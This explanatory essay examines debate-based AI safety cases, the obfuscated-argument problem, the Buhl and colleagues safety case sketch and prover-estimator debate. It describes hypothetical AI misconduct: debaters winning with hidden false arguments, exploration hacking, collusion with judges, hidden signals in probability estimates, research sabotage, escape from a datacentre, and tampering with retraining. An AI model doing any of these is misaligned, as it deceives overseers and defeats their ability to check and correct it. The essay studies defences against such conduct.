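# Limiting debate-based AI safety cases to questions where honest arguments can be checked

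## Debate, safety cases and the problem of obfuscated arguments

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, usually copies of one model, argue about an answer, and a judge's decision about who won determines their rewards. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a system trained this way would learn to give true answers, because an opponent of equal ability would try to expose false ones.

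A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated deployment. If debate rewards true answers, a developer can use this in a safety case for a system trained by debate. The best-known obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a false argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate with feasible computation, even if both know it exists. A debater who can produce such arguments can win with a false answer, and where that happens, the developer can't conclude that the system is mostly honest because it was trained by debate.

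### How a debate works

Irving and colleagues started from the limits of human feedback. For simple tasks, a person can show a system what to do. For harder ones, the person cannot do the task but can recognise success. For example, someone who could not make a simulated robot do a backflip can still see whether it did one. For other tasks, a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one because the flaw in the bad one is too subtle. A second system could point out the flaw, but the person may be unable to judge whether the objection is valid, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and so on.

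Debate is a zero-sum game in which two debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the 2018 paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement can change the judge's mind, and the exchange stops when one side has nothing left to say that would change it again.

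All of this depends on the empirical claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Debate is a training tool, and afterwards a user can ask the system a question and take its answer without staging a debate. A single transcript proves little. As Beth Barnes, who ran experiments on debate at OpenAI, told Filan (2021), a win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent was actually raising the relevant criticisms. The method relies on honest answers earning more reward than dishonest ones over many debates.

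### Why debates are recursive

The full reason for an answer consists of every argument that bears on the question, every counterargument, and every reply to those. Together these form the full debate tree, which may be enormous and is impractical to examine in full. Debate tries to approximate the conclusion that a full examination would reach. Recursive debate does this by splitting a question into subclaims (smaller statements offered in support of a larger one) and following only one of them in each round.

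Counting primes shows how this can work. Suppose a debater states how many primes are below a billion and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and her opponent picks a half with a wrong count. She then splits that half the same way, he picks again, and after about thirty halvings one number is left. The judge only has to check some additions and test that number for primality, even though the original claim covered a billion numbers.

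*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical case, in which one debater submits a large software change and the other reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to one step inside that function, then to the behaviour of a library it calls, and finally to which version of the library is running in production. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

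With *q* subclaims at each round and *d* rounds, the tree has *q*^*d* endpoints, and the debate reaches only one of them. Irving and colleagues formalized this by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question. They showed that optimal play in debate can then settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponentially long. As far as anyone knows, the same judge working alone can settle far fewer problems.

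The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the authors offered it as an analogy, not as a forecast of what machine learning could achieve. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a later theoretical paper, identifies this assumption as a limit of the original framework, because the honest strategy had to simulate exponentially many steps. The prime-counting debate has the same difficulty. It works if the opponent knows which half of the range is miscounted, but an opponent who knows only that the total is wrong has to guess which half.

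### What a safety case is

Safety cases come from older engineering practice. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) note that six industries in the United Kingdom use them, and describe how AI developers might too. The developer writes the case and an evaluator, perhaps a regulator or an industry committee, assesses it. The main claim is that the system, if deployed in a particular setting for a particular period, is less likely to cause a catastrophe than some acceptable threshold (the paper's example is 0.1%). The developer breaks that claim into smaller ones and often draws the result as a flow chart in a standard notation, to show the evaluator which claims support which.

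A safety case needs a claim, an argument and evidence that fit together. If a company wants an AI system to do research on the company's premises, the claim might be that the system will not cause serious harm by sabotaging that research. The argument might be that training rewarded honest answers, that the system learned to earn those rewards, and that the few remaining errors are tolerable in that setting. The evidence would include mathematical results about the training game, records of the training run, and tests of the system. Evidence that the system won many debates would not help much if dishonest answers could also win.

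By 2025 companies had begun to promise safety cases. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists Google DeepMind as committed to safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI as committed to something similar. The paper sketches what a safety case based on debate would need, but Buhl, Pfau and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong one.

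### A false claim about a prime number

The clearest example of an obfuscated argument involves factoring a number *N* that is the product of two different large primes. RSA encryption depends on such numbers because multiplying the primes is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover them from the product.

The dishonest debater claims that *N* is prime. If *N* were not prime, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, so he divides that range into ten intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor of *N*. Exactly one of these ten subclaims is false. He chooses the intervals so that, as far as either debater can tell, each is equally likely to contain the factor.

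The honest debater knows that the argument is wrong because the Miller-Rabin test, which both debaters can run, quickly shows that a number is composite without finding its factors. But neither debater can tell which interval holds the factor. A debater who could do that reliably in every round would narrow the range down to the factor itself and so break RSA. The honest debater can therefore only challenge an interval at random, with a one in ten chance of picking the false subclaim. If she picks a true one, no later round can bring her back to the flaw. Even if she picks the false one, her opponent splits that interval into ten more and she must guess again.

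After six rounds, her chance of still being on the flaw is (1/10)^6, or one in a million. Her real odds are worse, because six rounds don't narrow the search enough for a judge to check the result. For an RSA number of 617 digits, six rounds of tenfold narrowing leave about 10^302 candidates in the last interval, and it would take about 300 more rounds to reach a single number that a judge could test by division. In general, with *q* subclaims and *d* rounds, the chance of still being on the flaw is 1/*q*^*d*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in training one would therefore expect to run *q*^*d* debates before seeing one in which the honest debater catches the flaw. In the other debates the false answer goes unrefuted, and if the judge lets it stand, the training reinforces it.

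The honest debater can also make her own case by presenting the result of the primality test with a proof that the test works. Her opponent then copies her complaint, saying that her proof contains a mistake somewhere and that he cannot find it either. Barnes and Christiano used a two-interval version of this exchange in *Debate update* (December 2020), but they did not think it would defeat a real debate. A proof about a primality test looks quite different from a bare assertion about astronomically large intervals. A judge might well accept that a mistake in the proof would be far easier to find than a factor of *N*, so that failing to find one is some evidence that the proof is correct. One could also ban bare assertions of that kind.

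They worried about arguments whose flaws are not exposed in this way, and described a general recipe for making them. To defend a false statement *F*, a dishonest debater chooses a statement *A* that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both *A* and "*A* implies *F*". One of the two claims must be false, because if *A* is true, then it cannot imply the false statement *F*. But nobody knows which one is false. Each claim can be split again using a new statement that is about 50% likely to be true, and however many times this is repeated, exactly one of the final claims is false. Twenty rounds of splitting produce about a million final claims, and the method requires no cryptography. In ordinary language, the dishonest debater does the same with plausible assertions about the subject that an honest debater might also make.

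### The human experiments

The recipe came out of experiments that a team at OpenAI ran with people in the second half of 2019. The team tested whether debate lets a layperson get correct answers from experts, with human experts standing in for capable AI systems. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the set-up in *Writeup*. Two debaters who understood some physics argued over a problem from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short and deceptive puzzles. One honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. A typical question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

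The debaters were the researchers and hired contractors. The judges were at first workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who tended to rush. Later judges were smart and motivated and spent about an hour on a debate, but they still could not reliably find the right answer.

The team spent most of the project finding out how the dishonest debater was winning and changing the rules to stop it. In free-text debates, the dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and steered attention away from weak points. The team therefore imposed a recursive structure, in which each side states a few claims, the other side objects, and the next round covers only one disputed claim. This exposed a problem with ambiguity. In the ice cube debates, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air bubble, and the dishonest debater used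 whichever meaning suited the part under attack. The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the statement, before it could know which part would be challenged. People cannot be copied, so the human experiments imitated this by backtracking or by bringing in a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate.

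Another change dealt with debaters who stalled by raising pointless issues. Anyone who wanted to choose the next subclaim had to give up a small part of their score. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can accept this loss because she earns the points back when she reaches it. A dishonest debater attacking an argument with no mistake in it keeps losing points and never recovers them. The rule again depends on the honest debater knowing where the mistake is.

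In one early debate, Barnes argued both sides of the question of which of two pipes squirts water further. She was confident that without friction both must squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts further, and she could not find the faulty step. Under the rules at that time, judges were to treat an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

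By December 2020 Barnes and Christiano regarded obfuscated arguments as the main unsolved problem. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples as trees of questions and answers, along with two honest arguments for comparison. Each honest tree already had around 30 nodes when less than half expanded, so length and complexity did not distinguish the dishonest arguments from the honest ones. At the endpoints the debaters disagreed by at most something like 96% against nearly 100%, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

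They put this down to a gap between knowing something and being able to show it. An expert may be rightly confident because of concepts and instincts built up over many problems. But the argument that a layperson could follow step by step is long and looks nothing like the expert's own reasoning, so those instincts do not help much in finding an error in it. They concluded that one can trust an argument only if a random search would turn up a flaw if there were one, either because the argument is small or because it stays correct unless it contains many flaws. They also believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either sort.

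The evidence for obfuscation is informal, and the researchers said that it "might be an important quantitative limitation". When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in these arguments, the answer was "Not systematically". A few months later, Barnes told Filan that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this". The researchers had produced a number of the arguments, looked them over, and judged that a practised debater could make them well. Barnes did not think that others should necessarily be convinced, though she was pessimistic herself and thought that the problem made debate significantly less powerful than they had hoped. Her assessment seems about right, since the experiments make it plausible that obfuscation arises in ordinary technical argument but do not show how often it does or whether trained AI systems would discover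 it.

Experiments up to 2025 mostly tested whether debate makes judges more accurate. According to Buhl and colleagues' summary, it did when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but there was no general gain when they had little or no such advantage.

### Soundness and completeness

Soundness and completeness make it possible to state exactly what obfuscation damages. A debate protocol is sound if a dishonest debater cannot gain from giving a false answer, and complete if an honest debater who knows the answer can win with it. It is easy to design a protocol with only one of these properties, since the judge could reject every answer to get soundness or accept every answer to get completeness.

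Under the 2019 rules, the judge accepts any argument that the opponent fails to refute. An honest debater with a long, correct argument does well under this rule because the argument has no flaw to find. But a debater who falsely claims that *N* is prime also does well. His opponent stays on the flaw through all six rounds in only one debate in a million. The judge accepts a false answer in the other 999,999, so the rule is not sound.

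If the judge instead rejects any long argument once the opponent alleges a flaw in it, even without locating the flaw, he correctly rejects the claim about *N*. But the same allegation also defeats a correct argument about icebergs with thirty or more steps, and a dishonest debater can make it without effort. Debate is then no longer complete, because an honest debater who knows the answer loses.

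Spot checks barely help a judge tell a correct argument from one with a hidden false claim, even if he can settle any final claim perfectly. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that an argument is correct throughout or has one false claim among a million final claims. If he checks one at random and finds it true, his confidence in the argument rises from 50% to about 50.000025%. To reach 99%, he would have to check about 990,000 claims and find them all true. With that much effort available, the debate would not need recursion, because the debaters could write out the whole argument.

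A more promising idea, which the same commenter raised in 2020, is to let the honest debater start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step but may well run into the same trouble. An expert's suspicion is often a feeling, gained from working on many physics problems, that one approach tends to get messy and another stays clean. That feeling may be excellent evidence for the expert, but it is very hard to defend step by step to a judge who has not seen those problems.

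Until someone finds a reliable way to tell correct arguments from false ones, a developer has to choose whether to accept or reject both where they look alike. For a safety case, rejecting both is safer, because the central claim fails if debate rewards false answers. Irving and colleagues compared the two outcomes: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." Prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, also rejects some correct arguments that it cannot distinguish from false ones.

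A developer who limits the scope of a safety case openly accepts this second loss. The developer specifies a class of in-scope questions and claims that debate rewards the correct answer to them. The developer makes no such claim about other questions, even when the system knows the answer and could give an honest argument for it.

The more useful questions this restriction excludes, the less useful the system becomes. Irving and colleagues proposed that judges should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified, but they recognized that a system that could plead ignorance about everything would be worthless. They also noticed that only one kind of error is easy to measure. A developer will see if the system declines too many questions, but if it answers a question it should have declined and its opponent cannot show this, the record of the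 debate may look normal.

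## Setting out the safety case and finding the claims that obfuscation threatens

The most detailed debate-based safety case is a sketch that Buhl and colleagues published in May 2025. It describes a hypothetical system and the argument its developer could make for deploying it, though some of the evidence in that argument does not exist yet. Earlier sketches covered systems that were too weak to do serious harm or that their developers kept under tight control. This one is an argument that a system capable of serious harm won't cause it. It was the first to rest mainly on theory about a training method instead of test results.

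Pfau (2025), a co-author of the sketch, explains in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that his team split the headline claim into smaller ones to show which research problems need solving, so that different groups can work on them in parallel. In the sketch's diagram, each claim rests either on smaller claims or on a box of evidence. The diagram also marks "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence. The team left boxes blank where it had nothing to put in them.

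### The deployment and the questions it excludes

An AI company uses a language-model agent internally to help with AI research and development. The agent is somewhat better than people at this work, but not vastly better. The company runs two copies of it.

One is an advisory copy, which discusses ideas, priorities and experimental designs with the developers but cannot run any code. The company logs and monitors these conversations to keep the questions in scope and catch misuse or attempts at manipulation. The other is a research agent in an offline datacentre. Developers send it a question that would take people one to two weeks to answer, and it works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, with free use of the datacentre's resources. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre.

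The main argument covers only the research agent. The advisory copy would need its own argument, dealing with persuasion, blackmail, misleading advice and staff who come to rely on it too much. The company would also have to show that the two copies together are no more dangerous than they are apart.

The questions are conceptual and empirical questions about AI research. One example is what rule a system that operates a computer should use to store context. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements, because they expect people to be less systematically biased on technical matters. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but if judges make the same mistake every time, training rewards the system for it.

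This exclusion still leaves many questions in scope that people judge badly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), co-written by three of the sketch's four authors, discusses how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether the next model is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. This question involves no value judgement, but experts may disagree about the answer and may be wrong in consistent ways. A developer therefore can't define the in-scope questions just by ruling out ethics and politics.

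The argument also needs a low-stakes deployment, in which no small number of wrong actions can cause unacceptable harm. The company can then find errors and retrain the system before they add up to a disaster. Given such a deployment, the safety case makes four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
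3. The error rate stays below a set limit during deployment.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The safety case defines honesty as giving correct answers. This is demanding, since even a false answer that the system sincerely believes counts as an error.

### Reaching an equilibrium

Two debaters are at an equilibrium when neither could get more reward by changing its policy, which is its way of playing across all debates. Training only gets close to an equilibrium. It may also settle on a policy that no small change would improve, even though a very different policy would get much more reward. The developer therefore has to show that a good equilibrium exists for debaters with realistic computing power, that training has converged, and that it has converged close to such an equilibrium.

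Buhl and colleagues ask for a mathematical proof that such an equilibrium exists. They had in mind prover-estimator debate, in which a prover, Alice, breaks the question into subclaims and an estimator, Bob, assigns each one a probability. The proof would show that Bob needs only a polynomial factor more computation than Alice. To show that training has converged, a developer could point to diminishing returns and to outputs that look at least roughly reasonable.

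The evidence that it has settled on the right strategies is much weaker. Algorithms can quickly solve related games whose strategies fit in a table, but a language model's strategies don't fit in one. The paper adds that a system may know things from experience that would take an enormous argument tree to explain. Barnes and Christiano found the same gap between what debaters knew and what they could show in the physics debates.

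The authors think the main danger at this point is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids well-rewarded behaviour in training so that the behaviour is not reinforced. They describe this as mostly a hunch, and the box for evidence supporting it is the first of the two they left blank. To rule out exploration hacking, a developer would need an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model has not left substantial reward unexplored. Nobody knew how to get a robust guarantee.

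### From debate to the full debate tree, and from there to the truth

Even perfect play would be of little use if the game rewarded false answers. The developer can't check the system's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with the full debate tree, which they call M. They treat M as a computation, too large for anyone to run, in which a simulated human judge decides every path.

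The safety case uses M to split the claim about correct answers in two. The first part is that debate approximates M, so a trained system gives nearly the same answers as M would. The second is that M is mostly true. If both hold, the system's answers are mostly true. The safety case compares a debate to a game of Go, which follows only one path through the possible moves but still gives some evidence of which player is better. Good debaters foresee how each line of argument would go, so the result of one path is evidence about the whole tree.

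Obfuscation undermines the claim that debate gives the answer M would give. Suppose the agent writes a paper concluding that a method removes a hidden backdoor from a model, based on an argument that rests on a million small claims, one of them false. If someone could run M, a judge would eventually look at the false claim, and M would reject the conclusion. But if neither debater knows where the flaw is, a real debate will almost certainly miss it. The system then gives an answer that M would reject, even though M is right and the judge has made no mistake about anything he saw.

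Once this step fails, the developer can no longer bound the error rate. The rate might still be low, but the safety case gives no reason to believe any particular figure. Training may still have reached an equilibrium, but that is no longer reassuring, because if obfuscation wins debates, a system that has learned to play well has learned to obfuscate. Buhl and colleagues make a related point about exploration guarantees, which are much less useful when the reward is bad because more exploration may not lead to better behaviour.

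The authors say that a real safety case should contain a proof that its protocol approximates M. Prover-estimator debate was still forthcoming when they wrote, but they were optimistic that it would avoid obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published the protocol, and claim that it mitigates the problem while keeping the efficiency of recursive debate. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on both papers, still sounded cautious in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. "We don't have a good solution to this problem," he said of obfuscated arguments, though he allowed that a different protocol might change that.

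Replacing debate with another method might not help. Pfau hoped that a developer could put a different oversight method into the same safety case and face much the same research problems. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the danger appears wherever a system is good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence that would overturn it. Any method that relies on such a system to explain its answers can return wrong answers.

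### Whether the full debate tree is right

The step from M to the truth has its own problems, some of which a developer could mistake for obfuscation. Buhl and colleagues list two objections to the tree structure itself.

One is that people know some truths only from experience. A researcher who has seen many projects fail may rightly expect a new one to fail without being able to show why. M might then reject a true answer, or at least not support it. The authors think this is especially plausible in AI research, where good taste in choosing projects is hard to defend by deduction. The loss is mainly in scope, but it could be large, because advice about which projects to pursue is among the more valuable things a research system could give.

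The authors worry more about the objection that terms can shift meaning between subclaims. A paper might use "robust" in one subclaim to mean that a defence resists every known attack, and in another to mean that it resists every possible attack. Each subclaim could look true to a judge who saw it alone, even though the conclusion is false. M may accept the argument if it consults judges only at the endpoints. Unlike obfuscation, this problem would remain even if someone could examine the whole tree, because M itself gives the wrong answer.

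The physics debaters ran into the same trick with "the iceberg" and used cross-examination to deal with it. Prover-estimator debate has no such check on consistency, so a developer who adopts it to prevent obfuscation gives up some protection against ambiguity. The authors hope that later protocols can protect against both.

M also depends on its judges. In training, a model would simulate human judgement, so the developer has to show that people judge the endpoints well enough and that the model imitates them accurately. The developer could compare human verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but good results there might not carry over to questions without known answers. The simulated judge might also misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. The authors expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

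Readers of the forum version by Buhl and colleagues pressed this further. One doubted that the full tree would find the truth in the cases that matter, even with a reasonable judge at every endpoint. Another feared that debates would push judges into unfamiliar questions, on which people reason slowly and often badly. Irving agreed with much of this second worry and said his team wanted protocols that report uncertainty when a debate leads to questions too different from those people usually get right. He conceded that the method won't be competitive if all the questions people most need answered are of that kind.

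The second blank box concerns stability. Training only gets close to an equilibrium, so debate reproduces a slightly altered version of M. The developer therefore has to show that small errors in the probabilities of subclaims don't change the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion needs a hundred independent subclaims to hold. If each has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%. At 99% each, it falls to about 37%, so errors of less than one percentage point can reverse the verdict if they all go in the same direction.

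Buhl and colleagues expected that most protocols which avoid obfuscated arguments would need the claim of stability, but they were not sure how anyone would support it. Obfuscation thus affects the argument in a second place, because a protocol may repair the step from debate to M, but only by relying more heavily on stability, for which they had no evidence. They pointed out that an unstable question need not make the system unsafe, because prover-estimator debate returns no answer to it. If that is right, obfuscation reduces the number of questions the developer can answer with debate, but does not make the system less safe. How much it does so depends on how many useful research questions have stable arguments, which the sketch does not estimate.

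### Keeping errors rare and harmless

A system can perform well in training and behave differently once people rely on it. To prevent this, Buhl and colleagues propose that the company continue debate training during deployment. The company would put every answer from the advisory copy and every action by the research agent to debate, and retrain the models at regular intervals with the same rewards. It would need evidence that retraining happens often enough and reaches every copy of the model.

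Retraining during deployment does nothing to prevent obfuscation, because it reinforces whatever the debates reward. If obfuscated arguments win, the system is trained further to make them.

The company checks the final research paper more thoroughly. It trains a separate checking model by debate, runs several debates about whether the paper contains false claims, and uses the paper only if it passes every one. Repetition helps when each debate has a decent chance of exposing an error. If one debate exposes a false paper half the time, ten independent debates will all miss it about once in a thousand times. If each debate has only a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the error, as with the false argument about *N*, a hundred debates will expose it at most about once in ten thousand times.

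The remaining claim is that the deployment tolerates the errors that get through. The authors cautiously treat each error as the worst one possible, as if the system were trying to cause harm wherever the judges could not catch it. They consider three kinds of harm (false research papers, malicious code hidden in the output, and the agent's escape from the datacentre) but work through only the first. The developer would argue that, given its error rate, the agent is unlikely to take enough bad actions in one run for sabotage to succeed. This argument requires a bound on the error rate.

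Some protections work even if debate fails. An offline datacentre still hinders escape, and regular resets make it harder for the agent to build up a plan over several runs. Neither does much to protect against a false paper that the developers read and believe. Obfuscation therefore matters more for sabotaged research than for the other two kinds of harm.

Buhl and colleagues also list several defeaters that solving obfuscation would not remove. Retraining might make the system more capable, so that it needs fewer actions to do harm. The company might not follow its own procedures. Separate runs might still coordinate, either because the agent interferes with the resets or because copies of one system reason alike. The agent might also write papers that mislead even though every statement in them is true.

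Pfau worried in particular about an agent whose answers are all reasonable but steer the company away from some line of research. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives a mathematical example of how this could happen. In the protocol it analyses, a debater reports a probability for each step of a computation, and the rules tolerate small inaccuracies. The debater can bias its estimates within that tolerance to convey information unrelated to the question. Small biases don't affect who wins, but the information they carry can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes a check for persistent discrepancies, which limits this behaviour but does not rule it out. The analysis involves no trained systems, so it shows that the behaviour is possible even when verdicts are correct, but not that trained models will learn to do it. A developer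 who restricts the safety case to questions where honest arguments win would still have to address this behaviour separately.

### The authors' own verdict

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques, and that developers need much better techniques before relying on arguments of this kind. In the forum version, which is a little blunter, they write that they intend to pursue the open problems but "aren't confident that the holes can be patched".

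Replying to a sceptical reader, one of the authors named the claim that the deployment tolerates errors, rather than obfuscation, as the weakest point. The author wrote that the sketch had given too little weight to the chance that the deployment rules would fail because the system persuaded staff to relax them or tampered with its own retraining. The authors had spent less time on this part because they hoped eventually to cover high-stakes deployments, where a handful of errors could be catastrophic and retraining would come too late. One of their ideas for those cases is to check many candidate actions before the system carries any of them out.

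The verdict still seems fair in 2026, partly because of the experimental evidence. Most experiments up to 2025 used a single set of reading-comprehension questions and simple protocols with little recursion, so they could hardly test whether obfuscated arguments emerge in long debates. Irving, by then chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation he and Pfau helped to found, told 80,000 Hours that models could still manage only a couple of turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy decayed. A lack of obfuscation in such short debates would be weak evidence about deeper ones.

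### Later safety cases and the problem of combining evidence

As of October 2026, no later sketch of similar detail appears to have used debate or another recursive method as its central argument. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) followed the sketch with posts on prover-estimator debate, systematic human error and misleading choices among acceptable answers, which address parts of the argument without replacing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the sketch and lists safety cases as one use for debate and similar methods, but warns that debate might not scale to superhuman systems. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight protocols in production.

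An external review of a different kind of safety case gives some idea of how a reviewer might treat one based on debate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside team's examination of Google DeepMind's argument that a system is incapable of scheming. The team found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved defeaters, and recommends that reviewers work through the entire argument looking for more. A reviewer of the debate sketch would have fewer defeaters to find, because the sketch already lists many, but most of those are unresolved.

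*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that alignment safety cases tend to justify a finished system, whereas older industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to most, because its authors wrote it before any such system existed and used it to choose their research. But the sketch gives little guidance on what a company should do if the evidence gets worse after deployment.

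Bowkis and colleagues, who also wrote the sketch, made the most important later addition to it, which concerns a different weakness from obfuscation. They consider AI agents that do alignment research and help to judge whether the next generation of agents is safe. That judgement has to combine many uncertain findings, which may share assumptions. Suppose each of ten papers has a 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million if those chances are independent, but 20% if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false.

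Debate usually breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which it is clear how the parts combine. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways, and so are not suitable for overall safety assessments. The 2025 sketch included the hope that several independent arguments could make a decent safety case even if each had flaws. The later paper makes clear how much this depends on the arguments being independent. For now, a developer might reasonably include a narrow technical question in a debate-based safety case, such as whether an experiment's code computes what the accompanying paper claims, but would have to exclude the question of whether the next system is safe to deploy.

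## Training with prover-estimator debate, which covers stable arguments

The question of whether an experiment's code computes what its paper claims is narrow enough for a debate-based safety case, but the developer still has to show that debate rewards the right answer. There is a mathematical proof that prover-estimator debate does this when the correct answer has a stable argument, meaning one that small errors about the subclaims can't overturn.

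A debater who makes an obfuscated argument wins the original recursive debate because the opponent has to pick the flawed subclaim and can't tell which it is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the opponent's job easier by having him, as the estimator Bob, say only how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice, the prover, then picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong and has to say whether his probability is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the flaw in her argument, she can't find a mistake in his probabilities either, and she gets almost no reward.

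### A debate from start to finish

The protocol handles yes-or-no questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a full argument that people could check given enough time. Before training, the developer fixes the number of subclaims per round (*q*), the number of times a claim is split (the depth, *d*) and the stability parameter *ρ*.

Alice opens by answering yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. The training software then draws a yes or a no at random, using Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round after that has five steps:

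1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims. Both debaters know the rule by which the answers to the subclaims settle the claim.
3. Bob gives his probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The software works out what these new probabilities imply for the current claim and compares the result with the probability Bob gave before. If the two differ in the direction Alice named, she earns a consistency reward proportional to the gap. If they differ in the other direction, she loses that amount.
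5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

After the last split, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice's final reward is the gap between that verdict and Bob's probability, and again it counts against her if she named the wrong direction. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The reward for a gap of a given size grows by a factor of *ρ* each round, and the largest possible final reward is 1.

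The judge gets the underlying evidence from a fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate, so Alice can't invent different evidence depending on which subclaim came up. This resembles the cross-examination rule from the physics experiments, but it keeps only the raw evidence consistent. Alice can still use a word in two senses in the subclaims higher up.

A very short debate shows how the rewards work. Suppose the code does compute what the paper claims, and Alice says so. She offers three subclaims:

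- the code matches a calculation done by hand on a small dataset;
- a second program, written separately, gives the same output on the full data;
- the code recovers a known answer from simulated data.

All three are true, and any two would establish her conclusion. The judge steps in after only one split, and *ρ* is 1.5. The opening reward is then 0.44, the consistency reward is two-thirds of the gap, and the final reward is the whole gap.

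If Bob tells the truth and gives Alice's answer a probability of 100%, she collects the opening reward of 0.44 and nothing else. If he says 40% instead, she gets the opening reward only 40% of the time, which is worth 0.18 on average. She then says that 40% is too low, and Bob has two main options. He can admit that all three subclaims are true, which implies 100% for the conclusion. This is 60 points above his earlier figure and earns Alice another 0.40. Or he can stay consistent by giving each subclaim 60% and saying that when they fail, they fail in pairs. Alice then picks one subclaim and says that 60% is too low. The judge finds that subclaim true, and she earns 0.40 from the final reward.

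Alice ends up with about 0.58 either way, compared with 0.44 if Bob had told the truth at the start. Bob can choose when the lie hurts him, but lying always hurts him more than it helps.

### Which arguments qualify

The proof that an honest Alice can win requires her argument to have two properties. One is that she can answer every subclaim in it. A decomposition is provable if a single strategy available to Alice gives the correct answer to the original question and to every subclaim at every level, for all but a small fraction of questions. The expert in the physics experiments rightly trusted her instincts about the answer but could not say which of thirty steps in a written argument were sound, so she did not have a provable decomposition.

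The other property is stability. Suppose Bob's probability for every subclaim is within some small amount *ε* of the right answer. The argument is *ρ*-stable if his resulting probability for the conclusion is always within *ρε* of the right answer, so a low *ρ* means a robust argument. The bound has to hold however Bob's errors are related, including when he expects several subclaims to fail together.

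Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a claim about a drug, based on clinical trials, for which *ρ* is 4. An argument has that value if, for example, it cites twenty trials and its conclusion holds unless at least five of them are wrong. If Bob gives each trial a 1% chance of being wrong when all of them are right, his estimates imply 0.2 wrong trials on average. The chance of five or more can't exceed 0.2 divided by 5, or 4%, since otherwise the average would be higher. His 1% error about each trial therefore leads to an error of at most 4% about the drug.

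The same reasoning applies whenever the subclaims are all true and count equally, so *ρ* is the number of subclaims divided by the number that would have to be false to overturn the conclusion. If a conclusion needs all of its hundred subclaims to be true, one false subclaim is enough to overturn it, and *ρ* is 100. For arguments with a less regular structure, the paper equates *ρ* with fractional block sensitivity, a standard quantity in complexity theory that measures how easily changes to groups of answers can flip a result.

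Citing more evidence doesn't lower *ρ* by itself. A conclusion that rests on twenty trials and could be overturned by five of them is no more stable than one that rests on four trials and could be overturned by one. A shared assumption makes an argument less stable. If three tests support the conclusion about the code and any two are enough, *ρ* is 1.5. If the conclusion also requires that the reference data are uncorrupted, a mistake about the data can overturn it on its own, and *ρ* rises to 2.5.

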